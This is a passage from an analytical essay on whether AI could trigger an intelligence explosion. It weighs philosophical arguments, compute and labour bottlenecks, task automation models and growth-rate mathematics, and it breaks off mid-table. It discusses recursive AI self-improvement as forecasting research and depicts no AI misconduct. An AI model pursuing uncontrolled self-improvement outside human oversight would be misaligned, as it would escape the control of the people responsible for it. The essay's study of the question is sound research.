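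This objection is strong against anyone who infers intelligence from transistor counts. It is weaker as a general law, because whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, and another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in odds. Chalmers recognized in 2010 that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, someone can almost certainly rescale the measure, perhaps with a logarithm, so that it fails.

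One response is to argue for an explosion without measuring intelligence. The forum commenter thinks the best arguments are economic and concern the price of a year of a researcher's work. If AI makes that price fall fast enough, machines could soon do orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people.

### Chalmers and the example of Turing

Thorstad then turns to the two best-known philosophical defences. Chalmers's argument starts with people building a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the proportionality thesis holds, that system can build one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

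Nearly everything depends on the thesis, but Chalmers offers little evidence for it. He suggests that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He then observes that fairly small differences in design ability seem to make a large difference to what people design, giving the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

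Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's example of Turing. First, it comes from a single moment, and one very favourable to Chalmers, because computing had only just begun and the easy advances had not yet been made. It can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the example, since Turing's machines arguably could not design anything.

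Thorstad has the stronger argument in this exchange. Chalmers wrote in his reply that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, about a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This argument has the same form as Good's, but nobody believes its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that teaching may run into the limits of the human brain in a way that AI design does not. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

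Chalmers also has a fallback argument that mostly survives Thorstad's objections. Even if evolution had brought human thinking close to the best possible algorithms, machines could still be faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being would be impressive even if the proportionality thesis were false, but it would need a great deal of very cheap computation, so the argument depends on how quickly computation gets cheaper.

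### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's defence in *Superintelligence* starts from a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that weighted effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the AI does the work and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves every time intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic and there is an explosion. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence doubles, growth is only linear.

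Thorstad finds five reasons in Bostrom's book to expect low recalcitrance and thinks none of them is good enough. Three describe believable improvements. Engineers could streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, train a system on far more text, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all this could happen but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough to matter. He points out that humanity already has the whole Library of Congress and that its benefits have been limited. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that systems might improve very quickly once they reason well in general. Thorstad says these only restate the hope that Bostrom set out to justify.

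A participant in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group on the book, came to a similar conclusion, that extra hardware and text are one-off gains and the world had probably used up most of them. But the same reader thought Bostrom's real argument was that optimisation power would rise enormously. That argument has held up better. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could support some 20 million artificial researchers, which would raise optimisation power even if the research got no easier.

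Bostrom also argues from history that if a system's capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, its recalcitrance must have been falling in the way a hyperbolic explosion requires. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because doubling chip capacity came to require eighteen times as much research as it once had. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising.

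That conclusion doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition. Recalcitrance is the effort per unit gained, whereas the eighteenfold rise is in the effort per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971. Effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000, which is less than Bostrom assumed but still enough for an explosion on his formula. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he denies that transistors measure intelligence. If each doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, then the effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold, and Bostrom's formula no longer predicts an explosion. The historical record can't settle the argument without a definition of a unit of intelligence.

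### How much of this reaches the weaker claim?

In its *Summary* of the paper, the Global Priorities Institute describes the target as AI that becomes many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within months or years. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress in months or less, without mentioning a multiple of human intelligence. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad described a "weak" version, in which AI merely grows until it reaches AGI, as "an entirely different claim" and a way of backing out of what people had said.

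It is fair for him to hold Bostrom and Chalmers to their words. But the definition used by Chan and colleagues is a good deal stronger than the weak version he describes, and three years of AI progress in a few months would be hard for a government to cope with even if it wasn't a singularity. His arguments are much weaker against that definition. He grants that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". If software efficiency triples every year, three years of progress is a 27-fold gain, or slightly less than five doublings. Returns don't need to hold up for long to produce that gain, and they can even be too low for a sustained explosion. In Forethought's fizzle scenario, software improves by about that much in under a year. Physical limits and the mismatch between transistors and intelligence hardly matter over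 so short a period, but bottlenecks do, because a slow enough one could keep progress from ever speeding up much.

Readers of the paper also disagree about whether the growth has to last. One commenter under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* asked why an explosion would need to last more than a few days. A defender of the paper answered that a short acceleration would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but nothing like crossing the edge of a black hole. The commenter replied that the break in history comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents in the world, however far AI goes afterwards.

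### Intelligence as something an economy has

Thorstad doesn't press the complaint that nobody can define intelligence. He said in the interview that people could base the argument on a set of a hundred reasoning tests instead, and that scores far above the human level would be worrying whatever they were called. The writer Magnus Vinding has a more interesting version of the complaint. He separates two things that people call intelligence: an individual's cognitive abilities, such as those IQ tests try to measure, and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Putting a spacecraft on the moon takes the second kind, and clever individuals supply only part of it. The rest comes from machine tools, fuel, factories, libraries and the work of many other people.

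Vinding thinks individual cognition is one of many limits on progress, so machines that surpassed it might not set off an explosion. Tools and knowledge have accumulated over the past 20,000 years, but human brains have not grown, and some populations back then may have had larger ones. He also argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a bad guide to the gap between AI and humans, because people acquired symbolic language and chimpanzees didn't, and a species can make that change only once.

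Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, adds that advanced tools have always helped to build the next ones. In an example he borrows from the software engineer Ramez Naam, Intel designs chips on computers that contain its earlier chips, yet the company's growth slowed as it got larger. If a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on software, Vinding expects that they would soon run short of hardware and energy. Whether intelligence can explode would then depend on whether the economy can grow explosively too.

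The historical record supports a weaker conclusion, because it shows what better tools do for minds that stay the same and includes no case in which the minds themselves improved quickly. At Intel, human engineers remained an essential part of the loop, and full automation would remove them from it. Vinding's argument is stronger against stories in which a clever program soon remakes the physical world than against a software explosion inside a laboratory, where the goal is better code and the main tools are computers the company already owns. Even there, the researchers would need chips for their experiments.

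### A society of copies

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take the social view further. They think the picture of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how those accounts served the economy, and the system was more capable than he was. They expect the next leap to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents, and they want as much work to go into institutions for those agents as into the agents themselves.

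Their most direct evidence is an earlier study in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and three other researchers found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce something like a debate as they work through a problem, with different perspectives that question and correct one another. The team then strengthened this conversational style and concluded that it helps explain why such models do better on hard problems. They also found that the style became more common during training even though the training rewarded only correct answers.

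This is decent evidence that argument improves reasoning. It is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the debate took place inside one model, with no other people or machines involved. If intelligence needs a society, a company with enough chips could run one. Chalmers gave this reply in 2012 to critics who said that AI would lack a body or a culture, arguing that builders could give it a body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Evans and colleagues themselves describe agents that split into copies, divide up a task and combine the results, and they foresee trillions of agents. A society that can add a million members in an afternoon seems capable of explosive growth.

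A million copies of one model may make a poor society, though, because they were trained on the same text and share the same blind spots. Evans and colleagues trace intelligence to distinct perspectives. In the growth equation, this lack of diversity would mean a low λ, because the extra researchers would mostly repeat each other's work. People also needed centuries of trial and error to develop courts and markets. AI agents could try out new ways of organising themselves much faster, at least for work that they can check on a computer, and many ways remain untried. Social scientists have spent a century studying how a team's size, hierarchy and division of labour affect its results, but according to Evans and colleagues, almost nobody has yet applied that research to AI reasoning.

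## Could scarce compute, unautomated tasks or slow experiments stop the loop?

A company that suddenly had millions of artificial researchers would still own the same chips. Some of its work might still need people, and its largest training runs would still take months. Any of these limits could hold the loop back even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because the simplest growth equation treats research labour as the only scarce input.

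### Compute as a ceiling

Researchers rarely know whether an AI idea works until they have trained a model with it, and training takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Sceptics conclude that automated researchers would soon run short of chips. Better-designed experiments would waste less computing, but only up to a point, and each new idea would take more experiments than the last. Automated researchers would also use up chips, since a chip running one can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

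How much this matters depends on whether compute and research labour are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as gas heating makes up for a lack of electric heating. They are complements if neither is much use without the other. A bakery with one oven gains almost nothing from a hundredth baker. Economists describe the range between these extremes with a constant-elasticity formula:

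Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often instead quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

With a negative ρ, research has a maximum speed that no amount of labour can exceed. Give the inputs equal weight, so that α is 0.5, and set today's compute and labour both to 1, which makes today's pace 1 as well. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, leaving a pace of 0.5^(1/ρ). At a ρ of −0.2 that is 2 to the power of 5, or 32. At −0.5 it is 2 squared, or 4. Tom Davidson works through these ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The same formula gives the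 pace for smaller increases in labour:

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Some sceptics take an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would cap the speed-up at roughly sixfold. According to Davidson, estimates from across the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15 (a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87), so the cap could be as low as about twofold or as high as about a hundredfold.

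A ceiling on research effort does not by itself rule out an explosion, since a short burst might be enough. On the inputs that Chan and colleagues use, software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months today, and each doubling roughly halves the pace of progress unless research effort grows. If effort jumped straight to a ceiling of 32 times today's level, software would become 32 times as efficient in a little over six months, and progress would then return to today's pace. Those five doublings would take almost two years at today's pace, so the burst would just about count as an explosion. With a fourfold ceiling, the burst would end after two doublings, which would take five months instead of nine.

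### What four companies' spending shows

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the laboratories' own choices. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and research compute. The elasticity is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to chip prices. It is higher when a company can more easily replace staff with chips, or chips with staff.

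Measured this way, σ came out at 2.58. Compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and the formula would set no ceiling.

Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, in which case the compute they need grows as those models grow. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu re-estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and got −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, and extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

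The two results conflict because the price of computation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. Measured per calculation, compute took a larger share as it got cheaper, which suggests that the companies were substituting it for researchers. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment on that scale rose faster than wages. Spending a larger share on these experiments as they got more expensive suggests that compute and researchers are complements, since the companies probably couldn't replace the experiments with more researchers.

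The data don't show which unit is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they accept that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year, though the two figures may define training differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

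If σ is below 1, a lasting software explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

### Do the biggest advances need the biggest computers?

The history of AI research somewhat supports the pessimistic estimate. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how a team at the University of Chicago sorted advances in language models since 2017 into two groups. Some help at every scale, while others help only large models and do little for small ones or even harm them. Multi-query attention, for example, which saves memory, looked unimpressive in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It later became important in much larger models.

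The team also tested several advances on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Three that work at every scale together gave the same improvement as a 3.5-fold increase in compute. Josephson estimates that advances that need large scale gave gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, and guesses that they account for about 99% of the cumulative improvement. Epoch AI likewise suggests that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a handful of such methods.

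Almost all of the scale-dependent gains Josephson found came from the Transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% figure is more a fact about one family of inventions than a general law. His team used a single small model and left out everything done after the main training run, though much recent progress has come from that later work.

It is also unclear how much the finding counts against a software explosion, because the leading companies already have a great deal of compute. Josephson's example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose most important innovations work best at scale. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and it ran on weaker chips. A company with 100,000 similar chips could in principle repeat that run in a little over a day. Even if it never bought another chip, the company could still make discoveries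 that need this much compute, but not ones that need a hundred times more.

Researchers may also have found so many methods that suit large models because those were the methods they looked for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies expecting ever more chips had little reason to look for others. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers could look for methods that suit the hardware they have, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

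### Why the formula may mislead

Davidson argues in a note for Forethought that the economists' formula overstates the compute bottleneck. Most estimates of ρ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have most of. A factory may take years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast artificial researchers might do it in days or weeks.

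The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the formula does leave out improvements in worker quality, which would be central to an intelligence explosion.

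Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. During a software explosion, the number of experiments they can run would therefore grow along with the supply of labour. A sceptic can answer, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, that only experiments near the frontier are informative. Better algorithms don't let researchers run more of these, because they improve the experiment and the frontier model equally. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

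Josephson calls this a fair point but thinks "small" experiments at leading laboratories have become very large by past standards, often using dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. This objection is weaker than it first seems, because a company with a fixed stock of chips could run a great many experiments of that size, provided they are informative enough. It would matter more later in an explosion if the most useful experiments kept getting larger.

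Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. He thinks unlimited superhuman researchers would surely speed up progress more than tenfold, which would put ρ above about −0.3, and he considers a value between −0.2 and 0 most likely. This intuition comes partly from conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic can reject it. He adds that compute would make little difference within that range until labour had grown enormously. That seems wrong given the table, where a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 32-fold at a ρ of 0 but only 10-fold at −0.2.

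In spring 2025 Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year despite these bottlenecks. Even with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a gain that large would take more than six years, so he would presumably give a smaller explosion a higher probability.

### Tasks that still need people

Even with plenty of compute, the loop could stall because AI can't do every research task. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) presents an economic model of research in many fields. In the model, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

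Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies here, since a very fast AI may achieve little if it can improve only part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can easily check its work, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

Tadepalli builds his October 2026 model around this problem. He divides research into many tasks, whereas the usual growth equation treats researchers as interchangeable. He also separates progress in capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

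Efficiency can't make up for a lack of capability. If AI gets ever cheaper but the list of tasks it can do hardly grows, people become the bottleneck on the rest. In Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above this level:

ceiling = L / (human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is now the number of human researchers, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, the ceiling is ten times what the researchers could do alone. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling is more than 350 times. So the last few human tasks are a severe limit only if extra work on other tasks is a poor substitute for them.

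Capability can't make up for a lack of efficiency either. If AI learns to do more tasks but still needs as much computing power to run, the company has to spread the same supply across more tasks and can't run more artificial researchers. A lasting explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, because the slower of the two limits the overall pace.

Tadepalli measures each by a return that has to be above 1. The capability return is the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles. His central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, compared with the 1.07 given earlier for efficiency. At these values, each doubling of cumulative research effort would raise the human ceiling about elevenfold but the supply of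 AI labour only about 2.1-fold, barely more than the required doubling.

The efficiency figure compares growth in AI's efficiency at fixed tasks, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses "time horizons" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people did half the work, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and another to 8%. He attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to software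 and the rest to larger training runs, which would not be possible with a fixed stock of chips.

This method assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but fail most complex debugging problems. Choosing a research direction might take an expert an afternoon and still be among the last tasks AI learns. If so, the capability return is lower than 3.45, perhaps much lower.

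Tadepalli's simulations end in an explosion when both returns are above 1, which happens in 49% of them. The capability return is above 1 in 85% of simulations and the efficiency return in 56%. In 37%, AI takes over tasks quickly enough but its efficiency grows too slowly. The reverse happens in only 7%, and both fall short in the remaining 7%. On this evidence, unautomated tasks are less likely to stop the loop than the cost of running AI researchers.

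The model leaves out the compute that companies need for training and experiments. Adding a limit on that compute could prevent some of the simulated explosions but could not cause new ones, so the 49% would either fall or stay the same. It would fall to zero if labour and large experiments were strict complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, but might hardly change if compute and labour were as easy to substitute as in their first. Tadepalli also excludes full automation and counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as cheaper labour on that task. Both choices may make the 49% too low.

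### Work that has to wait

Some research can't go faster, however many people or machines work on it. Chan and colleagues regard training runs as the most important case, because a run can take three months or more and the next generation of AI often can't start work until its run has finished. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calculates that the length of the development cycle limits how quickly gains can compound, regardless of research effort.

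A three-month wait for each run would not necessarily prevent an explosion. If a company completed four runs a year and each made its software four times as efficient, the software would be 256 times as efficient by the end of the year. At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, the same gain takes three years. But with long runs, each generation has to be a large improvement on the last, and this gets harder as ideas run out.

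Chan and colleagues point out that companies could also shorten the wait by continuing to improve one model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability with less training. With more efficient methods, a company would have to choose between a quicker run and a more capable model. There is almost no direct evidence on how much time either approach could save.

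A shortage of training data could also cause delays. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. The same method suits much of AI research, but a model learning biology may have to wait for cells to grow.

A wider problem is that research can't always be split among many people working at once. In an Epoch AI report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers would do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install and test them, and then use what they learned to look for more. The usual growth equation sets no limit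 on how much extra researchers can speed up progress.

AI research faces this limit for two reasons. Experiments contain long chains of calculations in which each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find. Trammell uses the term "parallelisation technology" for the tools and methods that help with this, such as software for managing teams of AI agents.

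What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress, but it will not keep accelerating.

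Unlike new human researchers, new copies of an AI can start with everything the others know, without years of training. They can also share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-off jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But he also thinks the copies' shared blind spots could slow them down, just as a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

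A one-off jump might fit several years of progress into a few months, since that requires only a handful of doublings. Limits on parallel work seem more likely to end a long explosion than to prevent a short one. But that is a guess, because almost nobody has measured how much AI research speeds up as the number of agents grows.

### Which bottleneck has the best support?

The case for a compute bottleneck is the strongest of the three, though it is far from proven. Companies use most of their research compute for experiments, and many of the largest past advances needed scale. Unautomated tasks limit progress today, but AI is taking them over quickly. Some work has to happen in sequence, but there is hardly any evidence on how much this would slow an automated laboratory. Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming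 and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The most useful measurement would be how much faster research goes when a laboratory adds AI labour and keeps compute fixed. A randomised trial could measure this, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, but their answers would be much weaker evidence.

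An experiment to distinguish between values of ρ would need a large increase in labour. In the table, ten times as much labour speeds up research 3.2-fold if ρ is 0 and 2.3-fold if it is −0.5, a difference that noisy results could easily hide. With a thousand times as much labour, the speed-ups are 32-fold and 3.8-fold. A laboratory could run a thousand times as many agents on a small problem, though it could not hire a thousand times as many people. Trammell proposes a similar trial, in which growing populations of agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, over a fixed period.

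If progress levelled off, the laboratory could give some of the teams more compute. If those teams sped up again, that would suggest compute was the bottleneck. If they didn't, that would suggest the problem was coordination or steps that must happen in order. The laboratory would then need to repeat the trial with larger models, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support different conclusions about whether useful experiments must get larger as frontier models do.

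## If the loop did sustain itself, how fast and how far would it go?

If r stayed above 1 and no other limits intervened, the growth equation implies that AI progress would become infinite within a finite time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), using inputs from Chan and colleagues, puts that point about 19 months after full automation and only two months after progress becomes ten times as fast as today. Nobody expects infinite progress, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point before then. The world might get decades of progress in a year if the equation fails late, but if it fails early, progress might double in speed for a while and then slow down again.

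### Three kinds of growth

Ord separates three kinds of growth that people often confuse. Software that improves by 10% every month grows exponentially, and after a year it is about three times as good. If it improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it grows faster than exponentially, and after a year it is about 310 times as good. Even if that pattern continued for ever, it would not reach infinity by any fixed date. The third kind, which Ord calls "singular growth", would.

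The usual growth equation gives exponential growth when r is exactly 1 and singular growth when r is any higher, so it skips the middle kind, which is faster than exponential but never singular. Ord shows that this is partly a result of the equation's form, because a slightly different formula gives the middle kind. A more important reason is that the equation treats progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to produce the next one. Real AI research goes in rounds, because people or machines have to find an improvement and build it into a system before they have a better researcher.

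### Why the length of each round matters

Ord calls the length of one round of the loop the generation time. It may be seconds when an AI rewrites the software tools around itself, months when it improves the training of its successor, or decades when it has to replace today's method of making chips. The fastest rounds also run out of improvements soonest, because rewriting the tools doesn't change the AI itself.

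If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so total progress by that date is finite, however large the gains. Ord proves that progress reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit.

Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These rounds shorten too slowly. About 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, and the AI's ability never becomes infinite, even if every round multiplies it by an enormous factor. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and the AI's ability becomes infinite even if each round adds only the same small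 amount.

Singular growth can still be very slow. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, which shrinks just fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in a finite time. If the first round took a year, growth would take about a century to reach infinity. A loop that could never reach infinity might transform the world long before then.

### Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor

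In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that artificial researchers would speed this up in proportion to their numbers, which he calculated would reach infinity in 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on how much people spent on them. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. For the 11-year case, he instead estimated that the research community would become at least 100 times as large, and compared the effect to receiving a century of inventions, from relativity to the computer, in one year.

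Ord retells the argument with the simpler numbers given earlier, where the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months.

| Doublings completed | Month, with no floor | Month, with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 |
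| 4 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 6 | 47.25 | 51 |
| 10 | 47.95 | 63 |
| Infinitely many | 48 | never |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. Then the first goes to infinity, while the second settles into exponential growth, doubling every three months. That is eight times the original pace, so computers improve 16-fold a year. A three-month floor would be very optimistic for chips, but a large training run takes roughly that long today.

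Growth becomes exponential here only because each round is limited to one doubling. By the fifth round, the researchers could finish the work for a doubling in six weeks. If they spent the rest of the three-month round on more research, that round would produce more than a doubling, and later rounds more still.

Li and colleagues analyse such a case, in which every improvement takes three months to reach the artificial researchers. They prove that any fixed delay prevents singular growth, where progress would become infinite in a finite time. But with r at about 1.4, growth is still faster than exponential, and eventually the total improvement squares about every 6.4 months. Software that was 100 times as good as at the start would become 10,000 times as good, and then 100 million times. So a fixed delay doesn't by itself keep progress manageable.

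The minimum length of a training run is also unclear, because companies could keep using some efficiency gains to shorten runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow an explosion. In its central case without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of the run. Progress still accelerates, but a little more slowly. If runs still took about 100 days when full automation arrived, though, an explosion would probably take more than ten months.

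Ord doubts that rounds can shorten indefinitely, and he seems right. Ten halvings would cut a 100-day run to less than two and a half hours, and some calculations have to wait for others to finish. But a company could make a lot of progress before it got that far.

### Four phases and several ceilings

Ord thinks one plausible path has four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at roughly a human pace.
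2. AI takes over more of the work and each round gets shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. AI approaches some upper limit, and progress levels off.

An explosion on this path is a temporary change from exponential growth to faster exponential growth. Its effect on the world depends on how fast the third phase is and how long it lasts.

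Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion might hit before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, which writers often assume are the only ones. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm. The starting AI may also have weaknesses that its successors inherit. Even if progress passed all these ceilings, a perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn some facts, and couldn't predict a sufficiently chaotic system.

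Training data might be another limit, since much practical knowledge exists only in people's heads. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that companies now improve their data using what people have written, built or demonstrated, but once AI surpasses people, it has to produce better data from scratch. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because training by trial and error already produces better-than-human data in some fields.

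Some measures of AI can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a machine makes a mistake every 10 hours, then every 100 hours, then never, its average time between mistakes has gone to infinity, but its reliability has only reached 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, behaves similarly. A system with an infinite time horizon could do every task of the kind METR tests, however long, but it might still be unable to keep learning on the job, learn from a few examples or think creatively. It might also not shorten the rounds of research, so a steep rise in time horizons is weak evidence that singular growth is coming.

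### Simulating the speed and size

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to put numbers on all this. Its simulations begin when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The supply of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. Three inputs largely determine the outcome:

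| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r, adjusted for the fixed supply of chips | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
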